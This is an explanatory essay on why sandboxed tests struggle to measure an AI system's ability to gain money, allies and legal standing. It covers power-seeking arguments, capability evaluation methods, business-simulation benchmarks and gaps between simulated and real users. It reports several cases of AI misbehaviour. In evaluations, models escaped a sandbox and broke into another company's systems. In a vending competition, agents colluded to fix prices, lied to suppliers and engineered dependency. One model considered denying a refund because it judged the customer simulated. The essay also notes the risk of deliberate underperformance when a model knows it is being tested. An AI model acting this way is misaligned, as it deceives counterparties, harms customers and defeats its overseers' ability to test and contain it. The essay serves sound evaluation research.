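# Why sandboxed tests struggle to measure an AI's ability to gain money, allies and legal standing

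## What is institutional influence, and why is it hard to test an AI for it?

Institutional influence is power that works through other people's consent and rules they accept. Landlords, trade unions, banks and popular local councillors all have some. An artificial intelligence (AI) system could in principle acquire it too, without breaking into anything. AI developers and government institutes already test AI systems for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as hacking, and those tests work best when the assessor can build a copy of the target. Institutional influence is hard to test for mostly because assessors cannot copy a bank's willingness to lend or a customer's loyalty.

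Institutional influence covers money, allies and legal standing. An AI system has money if, for example, it sells bookkeeping to small shops and controls the account that receives the fees. Allies are people or organisations that choose to act in the system's favour, like a shopkeeper who recommends the bookkeeping service to her neighbours. Legal standing here means the recognised power to own property, make contracts, employ people and sue, whether the AI holds that power itself or acts through a person or company that does. (Lawyers use "standing" more narrowly, for the right to bring a particular lawsuit.) An AI that runs a company in practice can use the company's legal standing to lease an office, for example.

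Each of these dealings has a counterparty, the person or organisation on the other side: the shop that pays the fee, the neighbour who hears the recommendation, the landlord who signs the lease. Any of them can refuse. A thief who breaks into a bank's computers needs nobody's agreement, so stealing money that way is hacking rather than institutional influence, even if the thief later uses the money to hire people or rent an office.

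### Why an AI might seek it

An AI system can pursue money without valuing it for its own sake. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes this argument about systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as business strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and their models of the world are accurate enough to represent how power would help them. If such a system pursues an objective its designers did not intend, and money, skilled labour or social influence would help, Carlsmith expects the system to take that into account in its plans. This reflects instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. In a small example he cites from OpenAI, software agents playing hide-and-seek in a simulated space learned to seize and lock the movable blocks and ramps,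 although OpenAI rewarded them only for hiding or finding.

Carlsmith's list of ways an AI could gain power includes theft, blackmail and hacking, but much of it is ordinary commerce and politics. A system could invest, sell goods and services, pay or persuade people to work for it, lobby, or back particular companies and candidates, and it could operate behind a shell company. Carlsmith notes that a system's main route to power could "rely heavily on peaceful means". He also warns that getting power is far from trivial for a system that seeks it, and that how much money it could control depends on where it starts and on its competition.

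In a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith sorted the conditions for this behaviour into three groups. He wrote mainly about an AI that tries to take over the world, but said the framework also fits milder attempts to gain resources or control.

- **Agency.** The system must be able to plan, its behaviour in the case at hand must come from planning, it must stick to its plan, and the plans it considers must include ones that gain power.
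- **Goals.** The system must care about some outcome in the world, over a period long enough for power to be won and then used. An assistant that has five minutes to fetch a coffee gains nothing from a scheme that takes a year.
- **Incentives.** The best plan for gaining power must look better to the system than the best harmless alternative. That depends on how satisfied it would be with the alternative, how much it values the end result, how strongly it objects to the steps on the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how much it dislikes the prospect of trying and failing.

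Commerce changes some of these quantities. A system with a firm aversion to lying or stealing can still sell software, and a failed shop probably harms it less than a failed break-in. But a business or a reputation can take years to build, so the condition that the system's goals be long-term enough is harder to meet.

The argument that AI systems will seek power is disputed. One objection is that many people with plans and foresight show little appetite for power. Carlsmith replies that this reflects their circumstances, since most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, even though most will not devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company. Other critics say that humans seek power because evolution selected for it, and that AI systems will have a different history. Carlsmith thinks this objection has a strong version, in which developers might succeed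 in training against power-seeking, whereas evolution involved no such effort. He also finds weaknesses in the classic argument. It gives little reason why an AI's goals would reach far into the future, and it assumes that takeover would be easy by many different routes. He argues that the incentives to seek power are much less clear when power is hard to win. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also treats the argument as conditional, and rejects the inference that every capable AI must seek power.

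An AI could also pursue influence without any unintended objective, because somebody told it to. For example, an owner might instruct an AI agent to make as much money as possible. It therefore helps to separate capability, what a system can do when it tries, from propensity, what it tends to do unprompted. The dispute over Carlsmith's conditions is mostly about propensity, so resolving it would not settle whether an AI could win money, allies and legal standing if it tried.

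### How a dangerous capability evaluation works

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno calls a capability dangerous only if it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm, however impressive the skill is. He compares the resources someone already has to the rungs of a ladder and asks which missing rungs the AI adds. In his example about influence, a model can write propaganda in bulk but does not supply an audience that trusts the author, so that rung is still missing.

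*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure in four steps. The assessor identifies a way the model could cause harm, designs a task that stands in for it, tries to get the model to do the task, and draws a conclusion about risk that should trigger some action, such as holding back the model's release.

Suppose an assessor worries that an AI could build a profitable company and spend the proceeds on people who will serve its aims. She cannot test that whole sequence, so she picks a proxy, a measurable task that stands in for it. For example, the AI might have to negotiate a good purchase price with a supplier played by a second language model, called a simulated user. She runs the task many times and tries to bring out the system's best performance with better prompts, more tools, a larger budget and more retries, a process called elicitation. If the system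 does well, the developer has a reason for caution. If it does badly despite her efforts, the developer concludes that it probably lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to release.

An assessor can conclude from a failed proxy task that a system can't do the dangerous task only if any system capable of the dangerous task could also do the proxy, as Barnett and Thiergart point out. The bargaining task doesn't meet this condition. A system that bargains badly could pay list prices or hire a person to bargain for it, so a low score is weak evidence that it can't do the dangerous task. Success is also weak evidence that it can, because a system that gets a bargain out of a compliant simulated supplier still has to find customers, open a bank account and keep its staff.

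Barnett and Thiergart identify two further assumptions: that the assessor has thought of every relevant route to harm, and that she has drawn out the AI's abilities well enough. They think assessors could perhaps justify these assumptions when the concern is a human criminal using an AI tool, because experts can work out what a criminal would try. They see no way at present to justify them for an AI that acts on its own. Such an AI might find a route no expert considered, or deliberately underperform, which is easier if it recognises that it is being tested.

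Assessors often run such tasks in a sandbox, a closed environment where they supply the contents and the effects are supposed to stay inside. This protects outsiders and lets assessors restart from the same point as often as they like. Containment sometimes fails. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. CSIS treats such failures as a reason why safe tests should not reproduce real settings perfectly, which it says they could not do anyway. It also asks that evaluation results be reported with their limits.

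A sandbox result can lack two qualities that social scientists call construct validity and external validity. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against narrow proxies that are easy to score, and describes two ways a measure can go wrong. It can cover only part of the ability, as a bargaining score covers only part of running a company. Or something irrelevant can raise the score, as when fluent, wordy answers impress the grader. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test conditions. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) frames this as the question of whether an ability that a model shows on a benchmark carries over to the place where people will use it. A bargaining test could have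 good construct validity and poor external validity if it measured real bargaining skill, but only against opponents who never walk out.

Tests of many other AI abilities also have poor external validity. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of AI systems for construct validity, external validity and coverage of the whole ability. Three of the researchers scored each study separately and settled disagreements by majority vote. None of the 19 reached high external validity. Largely because of such gaps, they judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the evidence's quality rather than an estimate of probability. The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it is a limited guide to what current models can do, but its argument about method is less dated.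 For the most dangerous abilities, they argue, responsible researchers may never be able to reach high external validity, because a fully realistic test would itself be dangerous. The eight properties they reviewed include persuasion and autonomous replication (an AI's ability to copy itself and keep itself running), but not earning money or gaining legal standing.

### A simulated network and a bank loan

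Hacking is the kind of ability that a sandbox tests best. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests for it with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built by experts for a model to attack. Its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, imitates a well-defended company network. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range was meant to test whether a model could find and exploit a way in by itself when the designers had not planted one. The result was very clear. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, broke in on every run they completed, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2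 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

The assessor could get such an answer because the target consists of software and settings. A server in a range runs the same kind of programs as a server in a company and responds to commands in the same way. The assessor can check the machines to see whether the attacker got in. She can also measure partial progress. On an earlier range with 32 steps, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. She can then reset the network and give the next model the same problem.

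Ranges also have gaps. AISI has described its ranges as lacking active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off an alarm, all of which a well-guarded company would have. But an assessor knows how to narrow those gaps by installing the tools and hiring people to defend the network.

Suppose an assessor wants to know whether an AI that runs a small company could get a bank loan. She can simulate much of the process, including the application form, the company's accounts and a loan officer played by a language model. She can also write a lending rule and check whether the application meets it. But a loan exists only if a bank makes it, so her test shows only that the application met her own rule or persuaded a model that had no money at stake. Unlike a network break-in, which can really happen inside a cyber range, a bank's decision to lend can't be reproduced in the sandbox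 for her to check.

Banks follow rules too, and if a lender leaves the decision to a scoring formula and is willing to share that formula, an assessor could copy it much as she copies a server. This would improve the test, and it suggests that networks and institutions differ partly in degree. But the formula covers only part of the decision. It takes a trading history as its input, and somebody has to have traded with the company to produce one. A bank also decides which cases its staff should review by hand, and it can change the formula when it notices a new kind of applicant. Records of past lending are of limited help because they mostly describe companies run by people. They cannot show how a loan officer would react on learning that no person made the decisions at the company applying for the loan.

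In a simulated loan, no real bank risks its own money, draws on its own information or has the freedom to refuse for reasons the assessor never thought of. A test that replaces the bank with a model or a rule therefore can't measure whether the AI could get a real bank to lend to it.

A sandboxed test is also too short. A bank may want to see a year or two of accounts before it lends, and it finds out whether the loan was good only as the repayments come in. An AI that writes an excellent application in an afternoon has not shown that it could keep a business solvent for that long, or keep the bank's trust after a bad quarter.

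Finally, other people influence the bank's decision. The bank may ask a supplier for a reference or look up what other lenders have done, and its staff read the news. One loan can make the next easier to get, because others take it as a sign that the company is sound. But if one lender finds out that an AI runs the company and warns the others, loan officers who review later applications will already know about the AI.

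## How do simulated business tests work, and where do they depart from reality?

Researchers usually test whether an AI can make money by having it run a simulated business. The AI chooses what to buy, what to charge and what to write to its suppliers, and software simulates everyone it deals with. These tests are good at showing whether an AI can keep a simple business going for a simulated year. They are much weaker evidence of how real customers, suppliers and banks would treat it, because a programmer or another language model determines the simulated responses.

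### A year with a vending machine

The best-known of these tests is Vending-Bench, from the AI testing company Andon Labs. Backlund and Petersson (2025) designed the first version mainly to find out whether a language model could stay coherent through a long job in which each step is easy. They also chose the task because running a vending machine means acquiring capital, which they called "a necessity in many hypothetical dangerous AI scenarios". The benchmark therefore began partly as a dangerous capability evaluation, with the machine's takings as a proxy for the ability to gather resources. They also saw a risk that developers would strengthen that ability by training their models to do well on the benchmark.

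In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of the test, the AI starts with $500 and a vending machine on a street in San Francisco. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, moves deliveries from a storage room to the machine, and sets the prices. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the AI fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Otherwise it lasts a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the bank balance on the last day, so unsold stock doesn't count, although the first version counted it at its wholesale price. Andon Labs runs each model five times and reports the average.

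Backlund and Petersson described how the first version simulates suppliers and customers. When the AI addresses an email to a real wholesaler, the software looks up what that company sells, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes the reply. GPT-4o also generates three numbers for each product: a normal price, the number of units that sell at that price, and how strongly sales fall as the price rises. Suppose a drink normally costs $2.00, ten sell each day at that price, and each 1% rise in price cuts sales by 1.5%. An AI that charges $2.40, which is 20% more, can expect to sell about seven a day. The program then adjusts sales for the weekday, month and weather, cuts them by up to half if the machine offers too many different products, and adds random noise.

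Andon Labs drew on its experience running real vending machines to make Vending-Bench 2 harder than the first version. Some suppliers now quote absurd prices or switch the goods after a deal, and honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. However, *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, notes that a language model makes up the prices and demand in both versions, although the product and supplier names are real.

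In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the table with an average of about $15,500, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at about $11,200. The best score had been rising by roughly $820 a month. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the easier first version with an average of $2,218, but it sometimes failed badly. In one run it wrongly believed that its orders had arrived, could not stock the machine, announced that the business was closing, and tried to contact the FBI when the $2 fee kept leaving its account. Andon Labs says the leading models now work steadily all year and find good prices by bargaining or switching suppliers.

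These results are hard to compare with a person's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000 in a year, four times GPT-6 Astra's average, but nobody has earned that amount. One person played the first version for five hours without preparation and finished with $844, well below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average.

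A model's score also depends on what its developer chose to teach it. In *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk named after the benchmark, Petersson (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than the older Opus 4.7, which surprised his team. They then read in Anthropic's documentation that the company had removed part of the training meant to build business skills. If that explains the result, a low score on Vending-Bench 2 is poor evidence that a model of that size could not learn to do better.

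For an assessor who cares about institutional influence, the AI's starting position in Vending-Bench 2 matters as much as its score. The AI works for a company called Vendings and Stuff and starts with a bank account, an email address, a storage room and a machine in a good spot. Outside the simulation, a bank would have to open the account and a landlord would have to agree to the spot. The score therefore measures how well the AI manages a business that already has some legal standing.

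### Competing with other AIs

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, in which several AI agents each manage a machine at the same location. They can undercut each other, trade or make agreements, but each is scored separately. In the summer of 2026 the contestants were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which emailed one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), reported that GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 and then cut its own price to $2.14. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel to fix prices in an earlier round.

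Nobody had told the models to collude. Petersson adds that one agent lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer, and that Claude Fable identified a way to profit by making another operator depend on a supply chain it controlled. These are recognisable ways of gaining influence over others, and in that respect Arena is closer to the subject than the solo test. But the agents were winning over other language models. A human shopkeeper who received GPT-5.6 Sol's email might have refused because price-fixing is illegal, or shown the email to a lawyer.

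The agents' conduct is also difficult to interpret. Petersson describes a run in which Claude Fable considered refusing a refund for a faulty item because it reasoned that the customer was simulated and so could not be harmed. This is an example of evaluation awareness, an AI system's recognition that it is or may be under test. An AI that cheats customers because it thinks they are simulated might treat real ones well, while an AI that behaves well because it suspects a test might cheat real customers. A simulated market is therefore better suited to showing that an AI can form a cartel than to estimating how often it would form one in a real market.

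### Replacing talkative suppliers with rules

A supplier played by a language model loses nothing when it agrees to a bad deal. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) criticise Vending-Bench for this in *CEO-BENCH*, because such a supplier may reward an AI for promises that no real company would believe. Fan and colleagues also object that an eloquent AI could talk a simulated supplier into selling below its own minimum price, so the test would measure skill at manipulating language models rather than skill at business. Several benchmarks from 2026 therefore use fixed rules to determine what the counterparties do.

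In E-Commerce Bench, which Fan and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba built partly from data on its shopping sites, an AI runs up to four online stores for a year, starting with ¥100,000. Rules determine every price, concession and refusal from suppliers, and a language model only puts these decisions into words. One supplier opens at ¥149.81 for an item that the AI can resell for about ¥200. Its rules forbid any price below ¥101.27, whatever the AI argues, and the AI never sees that limit. The AI can bargain towards the limit, but the supplier becomes firmer if the AI raises its offers quickly. About a quarter of the 576 suppliers are fraudulent. Some charge for worthless memberships, and others send defective goods or only 60% to 70% of the order.

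GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most of the 18 models in that test, ending the year with about ¥1.43 million on average, but it ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Most of the models also learned little from experience. When they bought the same item again from an honest supplier, 16 of the 18 showed no clear sign of paying less as the year went on.

CEO-Bench covers more of a company's work. An AI runs a subscription software firm for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research, negotiates with business clients and posts on social media. Each simulated customer has a hidden budget and a minimum standard of quality that rises with the price, and subscribes only if the product meets that standard. Dissatisfied customers damage the firm's reputation, and the damage spreads to similar groups of customers. Claude Fable 5 finished the best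 of its three runs with $12.6 million. GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt in the other two. A simple program that followed fixed rules and used no language model made $15.8 million. Chen and colleagues chose the program's settings by trying many of them in the simulator, an advantage the models did not have. Still, the result shows that the models missed a fairly simple way to earn more.

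*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), another simulated start-up, includes something like an ally. Finishing a job for a client raises that client's trust level and slightly lowers the firm's standing with all the others. Higher trust makes the client's later jobs easier, by up to half, and opens up better-paid work. The most successful models benefited from concentrating on one or two clients early. About a third of the clients are traps, whose jobs grow after the AI has accepted them. The test therefore measures whether an AI notices the benefits of loyalty and can tell good clients from bad ones. It can't show whether the AI could earn anyone's loyalty, because the designers built in the rule that finished work produces trust. The firm's staff are also fixed, so the AI can't hire or dismiss anyone.

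The fourth successor, *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), gives the AI more realistic products and slower feedback. Its simulated online shop is built around 98,843 products from a Chinese wholesale marketplace, with a year of real demand figures for each. Refunds and bad reviews arrive well after the sale, so the AI has to connect them with decisions it made much earlier. Three people with no e-commerce experience ran the same shop and ended with about 218,000 yuan on average. The best AI configuration, combining Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max with a software framework called Hermes, reached 27.3% of that.

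The same model made only about a third as much in a plainer framework as it did with Hermes, so some of the gap between AI and people in MerchantBench may come from weak elicitation. More elaborate software does not always help, though, as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on CEO-Bench in their own developers' coding tools than in a minimal set-up.

Rules make these tests fairer and easier to repeat, but they also remove much of what an assessor of institutional influence wants to see. A supplier that runs on a language model is probably too easy to persuade, and one that runs on a pricing formula can't be persuaded by words at all. Real suppliers are somewhere in between, and neither design shows how persuadable they are. The simulated firms also have few dealings with institutions. Chen and colleagues left out compliance, security and fundraising to keep the cost of each run down,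 so the AI that runs their simulated software company never has to satisfy a regulator or win over an investor.

### Swapping the simulated customer for a person

None of these business scores measures how much a simulated counterparty differs from a real one. Two research groups have measured that difference in a simpler setting, customer service. Both used τ-bench, in which a language model plays an airline or online shop customer who wants, for example, to change a flight or return an item. The AI agent being tested has to help the customer while following company policy, and software checks whether the company's records end up correct.

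In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with people and kept the 165 tasks and the agent the same. They recruited 451 participants, enough to cover every task three times, and also ran the tasks with 31 language models as the customer. To compare the models with the people, they devised the User-Sim Index, a simple average of six scores that runs from 0 to 100.

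Four of the six scores describe behaviour: communication style, how customers give information, how they handle uncertainty and ask for clarification, and how they react when something goes wrong. Each of these combines several measurable features. For each feature, the researchers take the lower of the human and simulated values, double it, divide by the sum of both and multiply by 100. For example, GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, so its politeness score is 2 × 15.3 ÷ 64.3 × 100, or about 48 out of 100. The fifth score measures how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people, on tasks grouped by difficulty. For the sixth, the researchers compare the survey ratings that the simulator and the people gave the agent.

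The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared one group of participants with another, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100.

The simulated customers were wordier and more uniformly polite than people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's messages. Simulators also gave too much information too early. When asked for his name and postcode, one participant typed only those, and he needed eight turns to return an air purifier. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, added that it did not have the order number, and finished the same task in three turns. GPT-4o hedged twice as often as people did, while a model specially trained to imitate users hardly hedged at all. When the agent made mistakes, people accused it or bluntly repeated themselves, while simulators tended to politely suggest trying something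 else.

All this made the agent's work easier. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators, and its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people. The software's verdicts were also doubtful, since participants judged 70.6% of the human conversations it marked as failures to have been successful.

The index is a rough guide for assessing institutional influence because it gives style as much weight as outcomes. DeepSeek-V3.1 fell furthest behind people on style, scoring 45.1 against their 87.4, but was much closer to them in how often the agent succeeded. Someone who wants to know whether an AI could get a loan cares about the bank's answer and very little about how politely the bank phrases it. The human comparison is also imperfect because participants followed a script about somebody else's parcel or flight. A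 customer whose own money is at stake may be more stubborn than any of them.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated customers made an AI agent look worse than it was on some tasks and better on others. They had GPT-4o play both agent and customer five times on each shopping task, then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then took over as customers for these 18 tasks. On tasks where the agent had failed all five times with a simulated customer, it succeeded in 30.8% of its conversations with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five, its success rate with Americans was only 39.0%.

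Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks may be chance. If the agent failed a task five times through bad luck, the task would probably look easier on a retest. Chance is a less likely explanation for the fall from 60% to 39%. The agent averaged about 68% over all the shopping tasks with the same simulator, so chance would tend to move the 60% up towards that average. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because there were only three tasks at each level.

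The size of the error also depended on who the people were. The simulated success rate on the 18 tasks was 50% by design. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who speak Standard American English, so the simulated rate was accurate for them on average. With Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English, it succeeded 39.4% of the time. Switching the model that played the customer also changed the same agent's success rate over the full set of shopping tasks, from 67.0% to 75.9%.

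An assessor therefore can't correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed amount, and she may not even learn why the agent failed. When Seshadri and colleagues examined failed conversations, they blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people. Most of the failures with people happened because the customers misunderstood their instructions or followed only part of them. An AI that deals with the public has to handle such customers, and a simulator that follows its script closely gives it little practice.

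### How much better can the simulators get?

Better simulators might close the gap, and researchers have made several attempts to build them. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed by revealing information gradually, varying its tone, showing uncertainty, pushing back and getting frustrated. As they had hoped, the share of its messages containing polite words fell, from 44% to 28%, compared with 11% for people on these tasks. But it now expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and it showed less emotion than before. Its score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rate with it moved further from the agent's success rate with people.

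Fine-tuning models to imitate users or sound human has not worked so far either. The four fine-tuned models among the 31 simulators scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below the better general-purpose models. Most of the four were small, and Zhou and colleagues think they struggled to follow complicated instructions, so a larger model with the same training might do better. General progress in AI may not solve the problem, because in most of the model families the researchers tested, more capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

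Seshadri and colleagues found, however, that telling simulated customers to be less polite reduced the error for some of the groups that the simulator had represented worst. Zhou and colleagues consider their own experiment with instructions too small to show that the approach can't work. They suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then giving people a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the main conclusions.

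Andon Labs has tried to make the AI's situation more realistic, rather than its simulated customers. Petersson describes copying a real business at a chosen moment, including everything the AI has done and written there, and continuing the copy as a simulation. The AI then has a real history, and he reports that it seems much less aware of being in a simulation, at least for the first few turns. The copy can also be run repeatedly. When an AI that ran a real radio station agreed to play a song with strong Nazi associations, his team put the same request to several models 25 times each. Grok 4.3 played it more than 90% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. This method is good for studying what an AI does in a realistic position, but less useful for studying how other people respond, because the listeners, customers and suppliers are simulated from the moment of copying.

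### Simulating a bank

A customer who wants to return an air purifier is one of the easiest people to simulate. The conversation is short, the customer wants one thing, and a researcher can hire hundreds of people to check the result. An AI seeking institutional influence would also have to deal with banks, regulators and trade unions, which are harder to simulate.

A language model can write what a banker, regulator or union official might say, but it has no legal duties and no members to answer to. A real bank risks its own money, keeps a file on the applicant, must by law find out who controls a company before opening an account, and employs people to look for false applications that seem convincing. A regulator doesn't gain a sale by approving an application, and it can ask for more documents, let the application wait, open an investigation or change the rules for everyone. Union officials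 answer to members who may fear that an AI will take their jobs, and who can vote the officials out.

Programmers can build some of this into a simulation. The suppliers in E-Commerce Bench have a minimum price and a record of past deals, which are simple versions of a stake and a memory. Distrust of an AI is harder to simulate because someone has to decide how strong it is. Suppose an assessor writes a rule under which a simulated bank rejects an extra 30% of applications once it learns that an AI runs the company. The AI's success then depends heavily on a number she made up. Repeating the test with 10% and 90% would usefully show how much the result changes, but she still wouldn't know which figure is closest to the truth.

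This is normally settled by checking the simulator against real sales records. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) did so in *AutoVend*, which simulates a network of 20 vending machines, using six months of a commercial operator's sales, about 220,000 items. They set the simulator's main values from the earlier records, then used it to predict sales on 67 machines over the last eight weeks. Its prediction of total sales was within 0.7% of the real figure. Its predictions for a single machine in a single week were off by 47% on average, compared with 56% for a forecast that carried forward sales from the previous four weeks. Simulated demand tested in this way has a much firmer basis than demand calculated from three numbers that GPT-4o made up.

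But the check did not cover how customers respond to price changes, and the researchers chose the values for that response themselves. An AI that runs the machines can change prices at any time, so its profit depends partly on values that nobody has compared with reality. Sales records are more useful for predicting what will happen if a business carries on much as before than if a new manager tries something new.

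The problem is worse for a simulated bank, because checking it is circular. To tell whether it is accurate, an assessor would need records of how real banks decided on applications from companies they knew to be run by an AI, but those decisions are what her test was supposed to predict. If she had plenty of these records, she would have much less need for the simulation.

An assessor might need only a small number of real cases to test a simulator, which could then run thousands of variations that would be too slow or too expensive to try with real banks. She could also borrow evidence from similar situations, such as how banks treat new companies with unfamiliar owners. But she would have to assume that banks treat an AI like any other unfamiliar owner, and she could only check this through real dealings with banks. Those dealings might also change how banks treat the next such company.

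## Why do short, separate trials miss influence that grows over time and through other people?

Even a trial with real customers and real money could miss most of an AI's potential influence. Trials tend to be short, and each one begins with no customers or reputation. A working business keeps its earnings from one month and uses them the next. Its customers also talk to one another, and rivals, banks and regulators respond to what it does.

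### Two agents with $1,000 each

Imagine two AI agents that each start a business with $1,000 and reinvest everything they earn. One increases its money by 5% a month and the other by 10%. They are about $5 apart after three days, but after three years the slower agent has about $5,800 and the faster one about $30,900.

A three-day trial could barely tell these agents apart, because luck would change their balances by far more than the $5 gap between them. If luck moves each agent's balance up or down with a standard deviation of 2% a day ($20 at the start), independently of the day before, the slower agent would be ahead after three days in 46% of trials. The table shows how this percentage changes over time. Its dollar amounts leave out luck.

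| Length of trial | Slower agent | Faster agent | Chance that the slower agent is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days | $1,005 | $1,010 | 46% |
| One month | $1,050 | $1,100 | 38% |
| One year | $1,796 | $3,138 | 15% |
| Three years | $5,792 | $30,913 | 4% |

An assessor could average out luck by repeating the three-day trial thousands of times, which is feasible in a sandbox but rarely with real customers. She would still know only how fast each agent grows in its first three days, and few businesses grow at a constant rate. One agent might sell quickly to the nearest shops and then run out of shops to sell to, while another might look worse for months because it is doing cheap work for clients who will later recommend it.

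Allies and legal standing can build on themselves in the same way, as when one bank loan makes the next easier to get.

### Waiting for other people

Real counterparties need time to decide. A simulation leaves out that wait, so it can get through a year as fast as the AI can send its messages. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to write the app, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything for review, and Apple's decision came ten days later.

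About $975 of the trial's roughly $1,000 cost paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had decided. Partway through, the agent found a cheaper way to check, unprompted, and cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. But it couldn't shorten the wait, and a model that worked twice as fast would have saved about 20 minutes out of ten days.

Apple's reviewers also raised no serious objections, so the trial could not show how the agent would have handled a rejection. Other decisions take much longer. A court may need months to hear a dispute over an unpaid invoice, and an AI bookkeeper's client may not find out whether her accounts were right until the tax office checks them the following year. An assessor can pick counterparties who decide quickly, but then her results cover only those counterparties.

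### What METR's time horizon covers

The time horizon, a well-known measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, can't stand in for a long trial. It measures how difficult a task an AI can manage, and METR says explicitly that it is not the length of time an AI can act on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an AI should succeed a given share of the time, usually half. An AI that can do a two-hour task often finishes it several times faster than the expert.

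To calculate it, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, fitted a curve to each model's results. It is equivalent to

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which puts β close to 1. The formula then gives it about one chance in three on a two-hour task.

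Most of the tasks in that study came from software engineering and machine learning, and none required the AI to cooperate or compete with people or other agents. Software scored every answer, a single mistake rarely had serious consequences, and the environment changed little except through the AI's own actions. Kwa and colleagues also rated the longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as scarce resources and the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average task had 3.2 of these features, and none had more than eight. Each extra feature lowered success rates by roughly 8% from what the task's length alone would predict. But models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, which is some reason to expect progress in business too.

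METR extended the measure in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which concentrates on abilities useful for AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

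The update also includes a few tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design AI evaluations that METR's staff would find useful, and none of the designs met that standard. Unlike the older tasks, this one relies on human judges. However, the staff were judging finished work, whereas a client also has to decide whether to trust the AI with next year's accounts.

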